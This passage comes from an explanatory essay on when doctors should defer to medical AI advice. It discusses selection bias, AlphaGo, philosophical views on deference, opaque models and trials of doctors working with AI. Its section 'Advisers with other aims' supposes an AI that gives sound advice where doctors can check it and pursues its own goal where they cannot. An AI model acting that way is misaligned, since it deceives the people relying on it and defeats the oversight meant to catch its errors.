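The calculation also fails if the system's accuracy was measured on patients unlike this one. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, the system was correct for about 54% of those with kidney failure, and the specialists for about 80%. If their errors are independent, the system is right in only 23% of disagreements about patients with kidney failure, and in 80% of disagreements about everyone else. The overall figure of 69% combines the two groups.

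Disagreement is a hint that a patient belongs to a group the system handles badly. Patients with kidney failure make up 10% of that table but account for 18% of the disagreements. Something similar may happen with real systems. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* examined an AI that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. Its disagreements with cardiologists were concentrated among patients with several risk factors or known heart disease. The AI's average accuracy may therefore not apply to the patients in dispute, although the pattern doesn't show who was right.

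Tests often leave out the cases most likely to cause disagreement. Yi and colleagues dropped every image on which their two ear specialists gave different answers, and did not count them. The AI's 95% score therefore applies only to images clear enough for both specialists to agree on.

A case that is unfamiliar to the system may be just as unfamiliar to the surgeon, as when a patient has two rare diseases. Surgeons should therefore trust their own judgement more than usual in such a case only if they have reason to think that their accuracy falls less than the system's. A surgeon who understands how the two diseases interact has such a reason.

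### High scores that owe something to luck

Some systems score many possible treatments and recommend the one with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option chosen this way tends to turn out worse than its score predicted. Every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to rank first if the error is in its favour. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate will on average be too high by 0.85 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the errors. With thirty options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The problem is smaller when some options are much better than others, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirmed.

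The winner's curse makes the top-ranked option look better than it is, but that option may still be the best choice. Options with little data are a greater danger because their estimates can be far off. Suppose a standard drug has cured 70% of thousands of patients, and an unusual combination of drugs has cured 16 out of 20, or 80%. A system that compares only the cure rates will recommend the combination, and a doctor may well find that odd.

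Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind, and adjusting it more when there is less data. If similar combinations usually cure 60% of patients, and the system gives that background knowledge the weight of 40 patients, it should add 24 cures in 40 to the 16 in 20. The total is 40 cures in 60, or 67%, so the standard drug looks better. Another research group published much the same idea a year later, as one of its members recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). A doctor who distrusts a strange recommendation because "these things rarely work" is making a rough version of the same adjustment.

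With only two options, as in the operation example, the curse has little effect on the advice itself, but it may have inflated the system's score. Suppose a hospital compares thirty systems, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests each on a different hundred patients. Luck alone will raise the best score to about 92%. If the system in the operation example has a true accuracy of 85% rather than 90%, its chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 69% to 59%. The hospital can guard against this by testing the winner again on new patients.

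### Move 37

The best-known recommendation that looked wrong and proved right comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professional commentators took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake, and DeepMind put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) by Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, now called Google DeepMind.

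AlphaGo's move 37 shows that experts can mistake a brilliant move for a blunder, but a single example can't show how often they do. Two games later, Lee played a move that DeepMind considered equally improbable. AlphaGo replied badly while estimating its chance of winning at 70%. It soon made a series of moves that looked wrong and were in fact mistakes, and it lost the game. Someone who had learned from move 37 to always trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have trusted those moves too.

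Go players could tell the good moves from the bad because a game produces a clear result within hours. A player can still win despite a mistake, but a program can play on from the same position thousands of times, with and without the disputed move. The specialists can't treat the same patient both ways, so her outcome may never show whether the system's advice was good or bad.

In Go, both players also agree on what counts as success. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a near-certain win by a point or two over a riskier win by twenty. Some of its moves looked weak to professionals for that reason. A medical system might similarly look wrong if its developers trained it to prevent deaths within 30 days, because it could advise against a dangerous operation that would give the patient a good chance of ten more years. The system could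 be right that the operation makes her more likely to die within the month, even if the surgeons are right that it offers her the best chance of living another decade. The patient should then decide which matters more to her.

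## Whether an AI can be trusted on the same grounds as a doctor

The patient in the operation example has probably never checked a surgeon's reasoning. If one tells her that her gallbladder has to come out, she may ask some questions or get a second opinion, but she can't read the scan herself, and few people would call her foolish for agreeing. Defenders of AI advice argue that the specialists are now in much the same position as their patient. In steps, the argument is:

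1. Patients are right to follow doctors whose reasoning they cannot check.
2. What makes this right is that doctors have a reliable record.
3. Some AI systems have a better record than doctors.
4. Doctors may therefore follow those systems even when they cannot check the reasoning behind the advice.

The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In a February 2020 Twitter post, he asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

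A ban on the AI surgeon would be hard to defend. If its patients were like the human surgeon's, a ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients. But cure rates depend on who gets treated. Suppose the human cures 95% of early tumours and 65% of advanced ones, and sees equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 80%. An AI that cures only 92% of early tumours and 60% of advanced ones would still reach 90% overall if 15 of every 16 of its patients had early tumours.

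Hinton's patient also has an easier choice than the specialists do, because she can compare average results, as a city can when choosing between driverless cars and human drivers. The specialists might be willing to let Hinton's AI surgeon practise and still doubt its advice about a patient they have examined.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch give a version closer to the specialists' problem. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the reading of an imaging expert, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. They argue that if an AI outperforms the expert in every way that the expert outperforms the general practitioner, the expert is obliged, other things being equal, to adopt the AI's reading. They assume a future AI with more information than any human expert, whereas the system in the operation example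 may have less. The specialists are also sure of their judgment, unlike the general practitioner.

How an AI's record compares with that of experts depends on which experts it was tested against. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* describes a 2019 review of medical imaging. Across 25 studies, AI systems found 88.6% of the patients who had the disease, and health professionals found 79.4%. In only the studies that gave both the same cases, the AI systems' share falls to 85.7%. When the best AI is compared with the best human in each study, the gap almost disappears, at 87% and 86.4%. Newer systems have done better against ordinary doctors, but a surgeon at a leading hospital needs to know how they compare with the best doctors.

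### What patients rely on when they trust a doctor

Few patients know their surgeon's cure rate. They rely on the surgeon's training and licence, on colleagues who would notice bad work, on the surgeon's duty to them, and on the penalties for neglecting that duty. Some of these safeguards protect patients in ways that a record of results does not. Others may only substitute for a record that patients can't see, and an AI with a published record can do without those.

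A surgeon's training covers far more than the cases she has been scored on. The anatomy she learned applies to unusual patients as well as ordinary ones, and years of supervised work should teach her to notice when a case is unusual. A hospital can infer less from an AI's high score, because a system that does well on the test cases may fail on others in ways that no trained surgeon would. The hospital can partly make up for this by testing the system more than any surgeon would accept, running it on ten thousand old cases overnight and again after every update. Clinicians also test systems informally. Anna Goldenberg, who was helping to build a model that predicts cardiac arrests, said that they "throw some cases against the system" to see whether they trust it, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

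Regulators already license AI systems. By 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a device that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. But an update can change an AI system overnight, whereas a surgeon's abilities change little in the month after she passes her examinations. Moving a system to a new place can also change how well it works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

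A system can become unreliable even if nobody updates or moves it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine one that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so the system rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis when their scans are unclear. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. A local doctor might hear about the closure, but the system still leans the same way. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and since those patients do well, the operations look like successes. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would expose the mistake.

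A bigger difference is that another surgeon can usually follow a surgeon's reasoning even when the patient can't, so the patient's trust rests partly on the fact that somebody could check it. In the operation example, nobody can follow the AI system's reasoning. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) similarly argues that human experts share a framework that lets others partly reconstruct how they reached a view, which many AI systems lack.

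Hinton replies that people can recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how, an example he used in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. A radiologist who has seen a hundred thousand scans may recognise a tumour in the same way. People also misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so a surgeon's explanation of her decision may be partly made up.

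But her colleagues can judge her advice without knowing what went through her mind. If she says an artery is blocked, they can look at the scan, and the blockage is a good reason to operate whether or not it was what first persuaded her. Doctors can treat an AI that gives reasons in plain language the same way. Its stated reasons may not describe how it reached its recommendation, but doctors can check some of them against the patient's records. The specialists in the operation example can't judge the recommendation this way because they have looked for a reason they could check and found none.

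Penalties matter less to the comparison than a surgeon's duty to her patient, which is harder to replace. The prospect of losing her licence helps to keep a surgeon careful. An AI system has no licence to lose, but it also doesn't get tired. There is still a reason to penalise the company that built it, which might well skimp on testing.

### Advisers with other aims

A surgeon is supposed to put her patient first even when the hospital would save money by sending the patient home. An AI system's recommendations reflect whatever its training rewarded, and its customer is usually a hospital or an insurer. The recommendations may serve goals that differ from the patient's without this showing up in the system's accuracy.

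Suppose that half of all patients need an operation and that two AI systems each give the wrong advice to 10 patients in 100. The first makes mistakes at random, recommending five needless operations and advising against five necessary ones. Developers tuned the second to save money, and all ten of its mistakes are advice against necessary operations. Suppose also that specialists are wrong about 20% of the patients who need the operation and 20% of those who don't, and that their errors are independent of the systems' errors. When the specialists want to operate and the system advises against it, the first system is right 69% of the time and the second 56%.

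If the hospital knew that the AI's errors consistently favored another goal over the patient's interests, it could correct for them. The greater danger is that such errors may become more common than they were in testing. Random errors have no connection to anyone's interests, so their past frequency is a fair guide to the future. Errors that serve another goal occur when that goal conflicts with the patient's interests, and such conflicts may have been rare in the test cases but become common when the hospital runs short of money.

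An adviser whose errors are random becomes safer as its ability grows, but one with aims other than helping the client can become more dangerous. A clever, dishonest financial adviser will give excellent advice when clients can check it and recommend products that pay high commissions when they can't, so the adviser's record will look superb. If an AI system pursued its own goal in this way, its record on cases doctors can check would be a poor guide to its recommendations on cases they can't, which is where they most need to rely on that record.

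In 2020, Practice Fusion, an American company that made software for patients' records, admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that would lead doctors to prescribe more opioids. Lange counts freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice, but although the software has no financial needs of its own, its maker may have a sponsor. Human doctors have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery.

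A system's aims can also differ from a patient's without anyone being dishonest. It might rank cancer treatments by how long patients live, while a particular patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma recommend that such systems show several suitable treatments, with their risks, and leave the choice to doctor and patient. They blame the problem on the lack of choice, not on opacity. Véliz and colleagues are less confident of this, because if nobody can see why a system recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient can't tell how much pain the recommendation assumes she would accept for a longer life.

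A hospital can at least ask the developers what they trained the system to maximise, which they should know even if they can't trace how it reached a particular recommendation. Their answer will not cover aims the system picked up by accident. For example, a system trained on the decisions of surgeons who were paid per operation may have learned to recommend too many operations.

### Should the AI's verdict replace the doctor's own reasons?

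Even if the specialists are satisfied that the system has a better record and shares the patient's aims, they must decide how much weight to give their own reasons for operating. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when people recognise someone as an authority on a question, the authority's verdict should replace their own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. A specialist who followed this principle could still form a view about the scan, but she would give it no weight in deciding what to believe.

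A simple argument supports always deferring to an authority, though that sounds extreme. If the authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by agreeing with it every time, because letting your own opinion change the answer replaces a better judge with a worse one. Lange calls this the track-record argument and traces it to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

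In the operation example, the hospital can be less accurate if specialists sometimes override the system than if they always follow it. If errors are independent, the specialists and the system disagree about 26 patients in 100, and the system is right in 18 of those cases. Suppose the specialists override it in half of these disagreements and are no better than chance at picking which. They correct four of the system's mistakes and introduce nine new ones, so the hospital's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

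By the same calculation, overriding raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right, so whether experts should defer depends on how well they choose when to override. Most have chosen badly so far. Nine in ten of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and professors of otology who still rejected an AI's answer after a second look were right only 42% of the time. Zagzebski's advice would have served nearly all of these experts well, but it would have been bad advice for the remaining tenth of the judges.

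Lange rejects preemption for AI. He starts from a standard objection that an authority may not have considered everything the person deferring to it knows. He thinks AI makes this problem worse, because a system's success leads people to assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

He also objects that preemption can trap people who have come to trust a bad authority. Human experts sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but he argues that AI systems lack such warning signs. That is less true of current language models, which can express doubt and do contradict themselves, though the doubt they express is not always a good guide to their errors. Zagzebski's side can also reply that a specialist who gives up her own opinion about whether the patient needs surgery can still monitor closely whether the system deserves its authority.

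His last objection is that if the doctor drops her own reasons and the system gives none, she holds a belief that she can't explain or build on. When new test results arrive the next morning, she can't tell whether they undermine the system's advice, because she doesn't know what it was based on. She can run the system again, but until then she has no view of her own to rely on.

Lange proposes that doctors weigh the AI's verdict together with their own reasons, a position that philosophers call the total evidence view. In his version, the user should defer by default, but withhold deference or reconsider it in any of four situations:

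- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If the patient has kidney failure and the system does badly with such patients, the specialists should not defer to it. If her abdomen has gone rigid since the ward last updated the system, they should at least reconsider deferring. If neither is true, their only reason not to defer is that they disagree, and they have been right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the system. Unless those records count as comparable reliability, both Lange's rule and Zagzebski's require them to defer.

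The two views are therefore closer than they sound. Lange's rule mostly lists when specialists should stop deferring, and it leaves open how far they should then move. It is also easy to abuse, because a surgeon who dislikes the advice can nearly always find something the system plausibly did not account for, such as the patient's colour or how she winced when she sat up. If surgeons override the advice whenever they find such a thing, they will override it constantly, and accuracy will fall, as the track-record argument implies.

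"Comparable reliability" is also hard to define. Mishra asks whether an AI that finds 87% of cases is superior or equal to doctors who find 86.4%, and doubts that anyone can draw the line without being arbitrary. The distinction matters if doctors should defer to superiors but meet equals halfway. On one popular view of disagreement between equals, a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 30% and an equally good colleague who puts it at 70% should both move to 50%. That leaves them undecided about whether the patient has the disease, which is little help if they have to treat the patient that night.

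Mishra therefore sees advantages in a Bayesian calculation, which starts with the doctor's own estimate and adjusts it according to how often the AI is right and wrong. A more accurate system shifts the estimate further, so nobody has to decide whether the AI counts as the doctor's equal. Doctors can seldom do this with human colleagues because they don't know their colleagues' error rates, whereas those figures exist for a tested AI. Mishra also suggests that the doctor first form a view from the information the system had, then compare it with the system's conclusion, and only afterwards add what she alone knows. That makes her less likely to count the same evidence, such as a scan, twice.

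Weighing done this way answers the track-record argument in principle. If the specialists' reasons are weak, a correct calculation gives those reasons little weight, and the specialists will almost always agree with the system. Accuracy falls when people give weak reasons too much weight. Whether doctors should replace their reasons or weigh them therefore depends on how well they can judge their own reasons. A surgeon who knows she judges hers badly would do better to follow Zagzebski and replace them.

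Lange also argues that giving doctors' opinions weight in the decision protects their skills. A doctor who merely passes on an AI's verdicts will gradually lose the ability to notice when a case is beyond the system's competence. This danger is real, but doctors can avoid it without their opinions counting in the decision. They could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, follow the AI's, and later compare both with what happened. This would keep them in practice and help the hospital learn which doctors' opinions are worth considering.

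### Reliability without explanation

Everything so far assumes that doctors may act on advice nobody can explain, provided it is reliable enough. Philosophers of medicine disagree about this. Alex John London argues that medicine has always worked this way. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, though they oppose his view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless the simpler models benefit patients in some other way.

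Some medical explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false and that many women had lost far more tissue than they needed to.

Durán and Jongsma defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of this can come from comparing its results with known answers and experimental data, from checking that they don't depend on some quirk of the model, from its history of success and failure elsewhere,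 and from expert judgement. Relying on expert judgement is awkward when the experts think the system is wrong.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanatory software solves the problem. If a second program produces a coloured map of the parts of a scan that influenced the first, doctors have to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. But in another passage, they call transparency necessary for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, and Véliz and colleagues reasonably ask how the two claims can be consistent.

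Even Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what to do. They give the example of a system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about the treatment. A reliable system justifies doctors in believing its result, but acting on it takes a further judgement about which harms to risk.

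The comparison with aspirin and lithium has limits too. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. A doctor who prescribes lithium can also look up who took part in the trials and ask whether her patient resembles them. When an AI's advice is opaque, she may not know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation. The comparison with MRI scanners, whose workings few doctors understand, is also limited, because a scanner produces a picture that the doctor interprets, whereas the AI gives her a conclusion.

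A hospital could narrow this gap by running a trial of the AI's advice. But every treated patient in a lithium trial gets the same drug, while an AI gives different advice to different patients. A trial could show that following the AI's advice works well on the whole, but most of the advice it tested would be routine, and it might include only a handful of recommendations as strange as the one that worries the specialists. London's argument is therefore strongest for routine advice, where doctors least need an explanation.

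An explanation of how a model makes its predictions can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. In the 1990s, for example, researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Models trained on such data rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the patients in the data, because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have died. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues later argued for models whose rules doctors can read and correct, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

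London argues instead that the prediction in this case was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it for. He is right about where the error lay, but testing the model on more old records would not have exposed it, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial would have exposed it, though at some risk to the patients in it. Any lung doctor who could read the model's rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death would have seen within seconds that it was odd.

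The system in the operation example could have gone wrong in the same way. Perhaps past patients like this one did well without surgery because their doctors watched them closely and operated at the first sign of trouble. "No operation" would then be good advice only for a patient who got the same attention, and a recommendation without an explanation would leave out that condition.

### What patients and clinicians lose

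Bjerring and Busch accept that doctors will have an obligation to follow AI systems that outperform them, but they think that doing so will conflict with modern medicine's aim for doctor and patient to share information and reach a decision together. If the doctor doesn't know why the system recommends a treatment, she can't explain the reasons to the patient, who then has less information to consider. They don't say whether shared decision-making or following the AI should take priority when the two conflict. They also acknowledge that patients differ in how much they want to take part in such decisions.

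Explanations also have practical uses. A patient who understands how her doctor reached a frightening diagnosis may be less likely to deny it, and one who knows why she needs a drug that makes her sick may be more willing to keep taking it. A doctor who wants to treat that side effect with a second drug has to know roughly how the first one works, or she may undo its effect. The doctor doesn't need to understand the AI's computation for any of this. If the system suggests a standard drug, she can explain the drug herself. These benefits are reduced most when the recommendation makes no sense to the doctor either.

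Even that may be acceptable for patients with little left to lose. Someone whose cancer has resisted every standard treatment might sensibly follow an unexplained recommendation, much as she might join a trial of an experimental drug. But the patient in the operation example has an established treatment available, and surgeons who recommend it.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can also affect patients' health. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm they find opaque. If the specialists overrode an unexplained system in half of their disagreements with it, the hospital would be right 85% of the time, as calculated above. A simpler system that was right only 87% of the time would do better if the specialists found its reasons convincing enough to follow it every time. London could answer that the hospital should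 try to reduce the specialists' reluctance instead. Hatherley and colleagues reply that if the reluctance is widespread, designers have to account for it even if it is a prejudice.

Reasons for a recommendation help only if they bear on whether it is right. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which shows that the result is a good one. A program that highlights the part of a breast scan that led to a "high risk" result explains that result, but gives a radiologist who sees nothing wrong there little reason to change her mind. How explanations affect doctors' decisions in practice has to be tested by experiment.

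It is also unclear how much accuracy doctors would lose by using simple, readable models. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such models often do as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. If so, a hospital has no excuse for buying an opaque risk score. Mishra doubts that readable models will keep up as computing power and data grow. Rudin's argument also has little bearing on the language models that now perform best in tests on written cases, since nobody has a simple model that can read a patient's whole history and suggest a diagnosis.

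Much also depends on whether the AI advises a doctor or acts on its own. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor can sometimes confirm a surprising suggestion without knowing how the AI produced it, just as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's correction. An AI that suggests a rare disease, for example, may prompt her to order the blood test that proves it.

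The specialists in the operation example can't confirm the advice, but they can tell the patient that they would operate, that a system with a better record than theirs recommends against it, and what would happen to her if either recommendation were wrong. If she asks why the system's recommendation differs from theirs, they will have to say that they don't know.

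## How well people judge when to follow AI advice

To weigh the system's advice against their own reasons, specialists must be able to tell, at least roughly, when the advice is good. Experiments suggest that doctors can do this to some extent. With an AI's help they usually do better than on their own, but worse than if they had accepted every answer it gave. They reject a lot of correct advice and accept some that is wrong, and a citation or a fluent explanation can persuade them whether the advice is right or wrong.

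### Measuring trust

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. People have calibrated trust if they rely on advice more when it is more likely to be right.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. If a surgeon who is right 80% of the time copies every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time, her score rises by ten points, although she hasn't judged any of the advice. Researchers therefore count two kinds of disagreement separately:

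- **Adoption** is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Resistance** is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. A surgeon who follows all the advice would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who decides by coin toss would score about 50% on each. If someone can't tell right advice from wrong, their two scores add up to about 100%, so a higher total suggests some judgement.

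### Skin doctors and citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured adoption and resistance in 46 doctors who treat skin disease. The doctors were advised by CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and after each one saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

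| | Adoption: doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Resistance: doctor right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All such decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Doctor saw no supporting citation | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The two overall rates add up to 129%, so the doctors had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Although the rates are almost equal, the doctors turned down right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 17 times, because CORA was wrong much less often than they were. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors would have scored five percentage points higher by accepting all of CORA's advice.

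Citations strongly influenced which of CORA's answers doctors accepted. When doctors thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of its right answers but also gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. No passage can really support a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors counted a passage as support because it was about the right disease or drug, even when it lacked the fact that would settle the question.

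The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, and the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control how good the citations were. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already starting to agree with it may have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly attached good or bad citations to the same answers could test whether better citations change doctors' decisions.

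Doctors may also have been too strict when they saw no supporting citation. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but doctors adopted only 17 of those 50 answers. By being cautious, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33.

Citations also impressed the three physicians in a smaller study by Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. The physicians compared answers to 315 cases from three versions of OpenAI's models, one of which could search the medical literature and showed its searches. When they trusted that version's reasoning, the most common reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. They ranked it first in 23.9% of the cases it got wrong, but this is limited evidence of over-reliance because they had to rank one answer first even if all three were bad.

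### Whether doctors with AI beat AI alone

In the first well-known trial of doctors working with a language model, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and randomly selected some of the physicians to have access to GPT-4. Those with access typically scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers suggested that doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

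Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same kind of cases to test whether a better design would help. Their version of GPT-4 analysed the case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each diagnosis. Of the seventy doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The design seems to have removed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found, though the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots.

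The AI's advice also did some harm. When doctors saw the AI's opinion second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, the study of harmful advice described earlier, adds a randomised trial with a newer model. In it, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. They did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two messages per case with it on average and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4.

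People without medical training show the same pattern. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with and without an AI's prediction.

| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
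| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 69.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% |

People with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of these studies. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap to matter more as models improve. They argued in an August 2026 *JAMA* article that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors with AI at five basic mental tasks of medicine, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

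All five rows of the table come from written cases, exam questions or photographs, so the doctors had no patient to examine. In a hospital, a doctor and an AI working together might do better than either alone.

The unrealized gain in the NOHARM trial also depends on the kind of decision. A treatment plan is a list, so a doctor can add the AI's good ideas to her own. The specialists in the operation example can't combine their answer with the system's, so they can do better than the system only by identifying the cases where it is wrong.

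### Whether explanations help

In theory, an explanation should help people do that, because bad advice should come with bad reasons. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with severe breathing trouble had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also showed some clinicians a heat map highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

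Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps often highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but few clinicians seem to have treated this as the warning it should have been. Most did not know beforehand that AI models could be biased in this way.

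Heat maps also add little when the advice is good. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The extra gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

Explanations in words have done better in at least one trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning had accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A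 ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy over working without AI.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also received slightly better advice, so the reasoning may not account for all of their advantage. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 13 when it ranked five possible diagnoses.

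Xu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with 153 primary care doctors, who had to identify skin diseases from photographs. A prediction without an explanation helped these doctors most, and a language model's explanation helped them least. One possible reason is that explanations help people who can check them. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass behind the eye can look for it, but a family doctor who can't identify a rash may not be able to tell whether a description of its border is accurate. The two experiments also used different AI models and tasks, so this is only a plausible guess.

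For the lay people in the same study, explanations strengthened the effect of both good and bad advice. When the AI was right, a language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for a bare prediction. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The explanations did more good than harm because the researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on about 10 of every 12. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, the explanations would do net harm once it was right less than about 58% of the time.

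### Who defers most

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), MIT's account of the same research, reports that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most. This is partly sensible, since someone who is barely better than chance at recognising melanoma loses little by copying a good system. But these people are also the least able to notice when the system is wrong.

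The lay people deferred to this AI too little. They were right 75.8% of the time, but would have been right 83.3% of the time if they had copied every prediction. The MIT account describes their deference as a danger, which it would be with a worse AI.

It also describes the doctors as resilient, because wrong advice did not mislead them. But they had few right answers to give up, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right for roughly 79% of the images. The right diagnosis was among the three they could list about 60% of the time, so many of them probably wrote down the AI's answer without putting it first.

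### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

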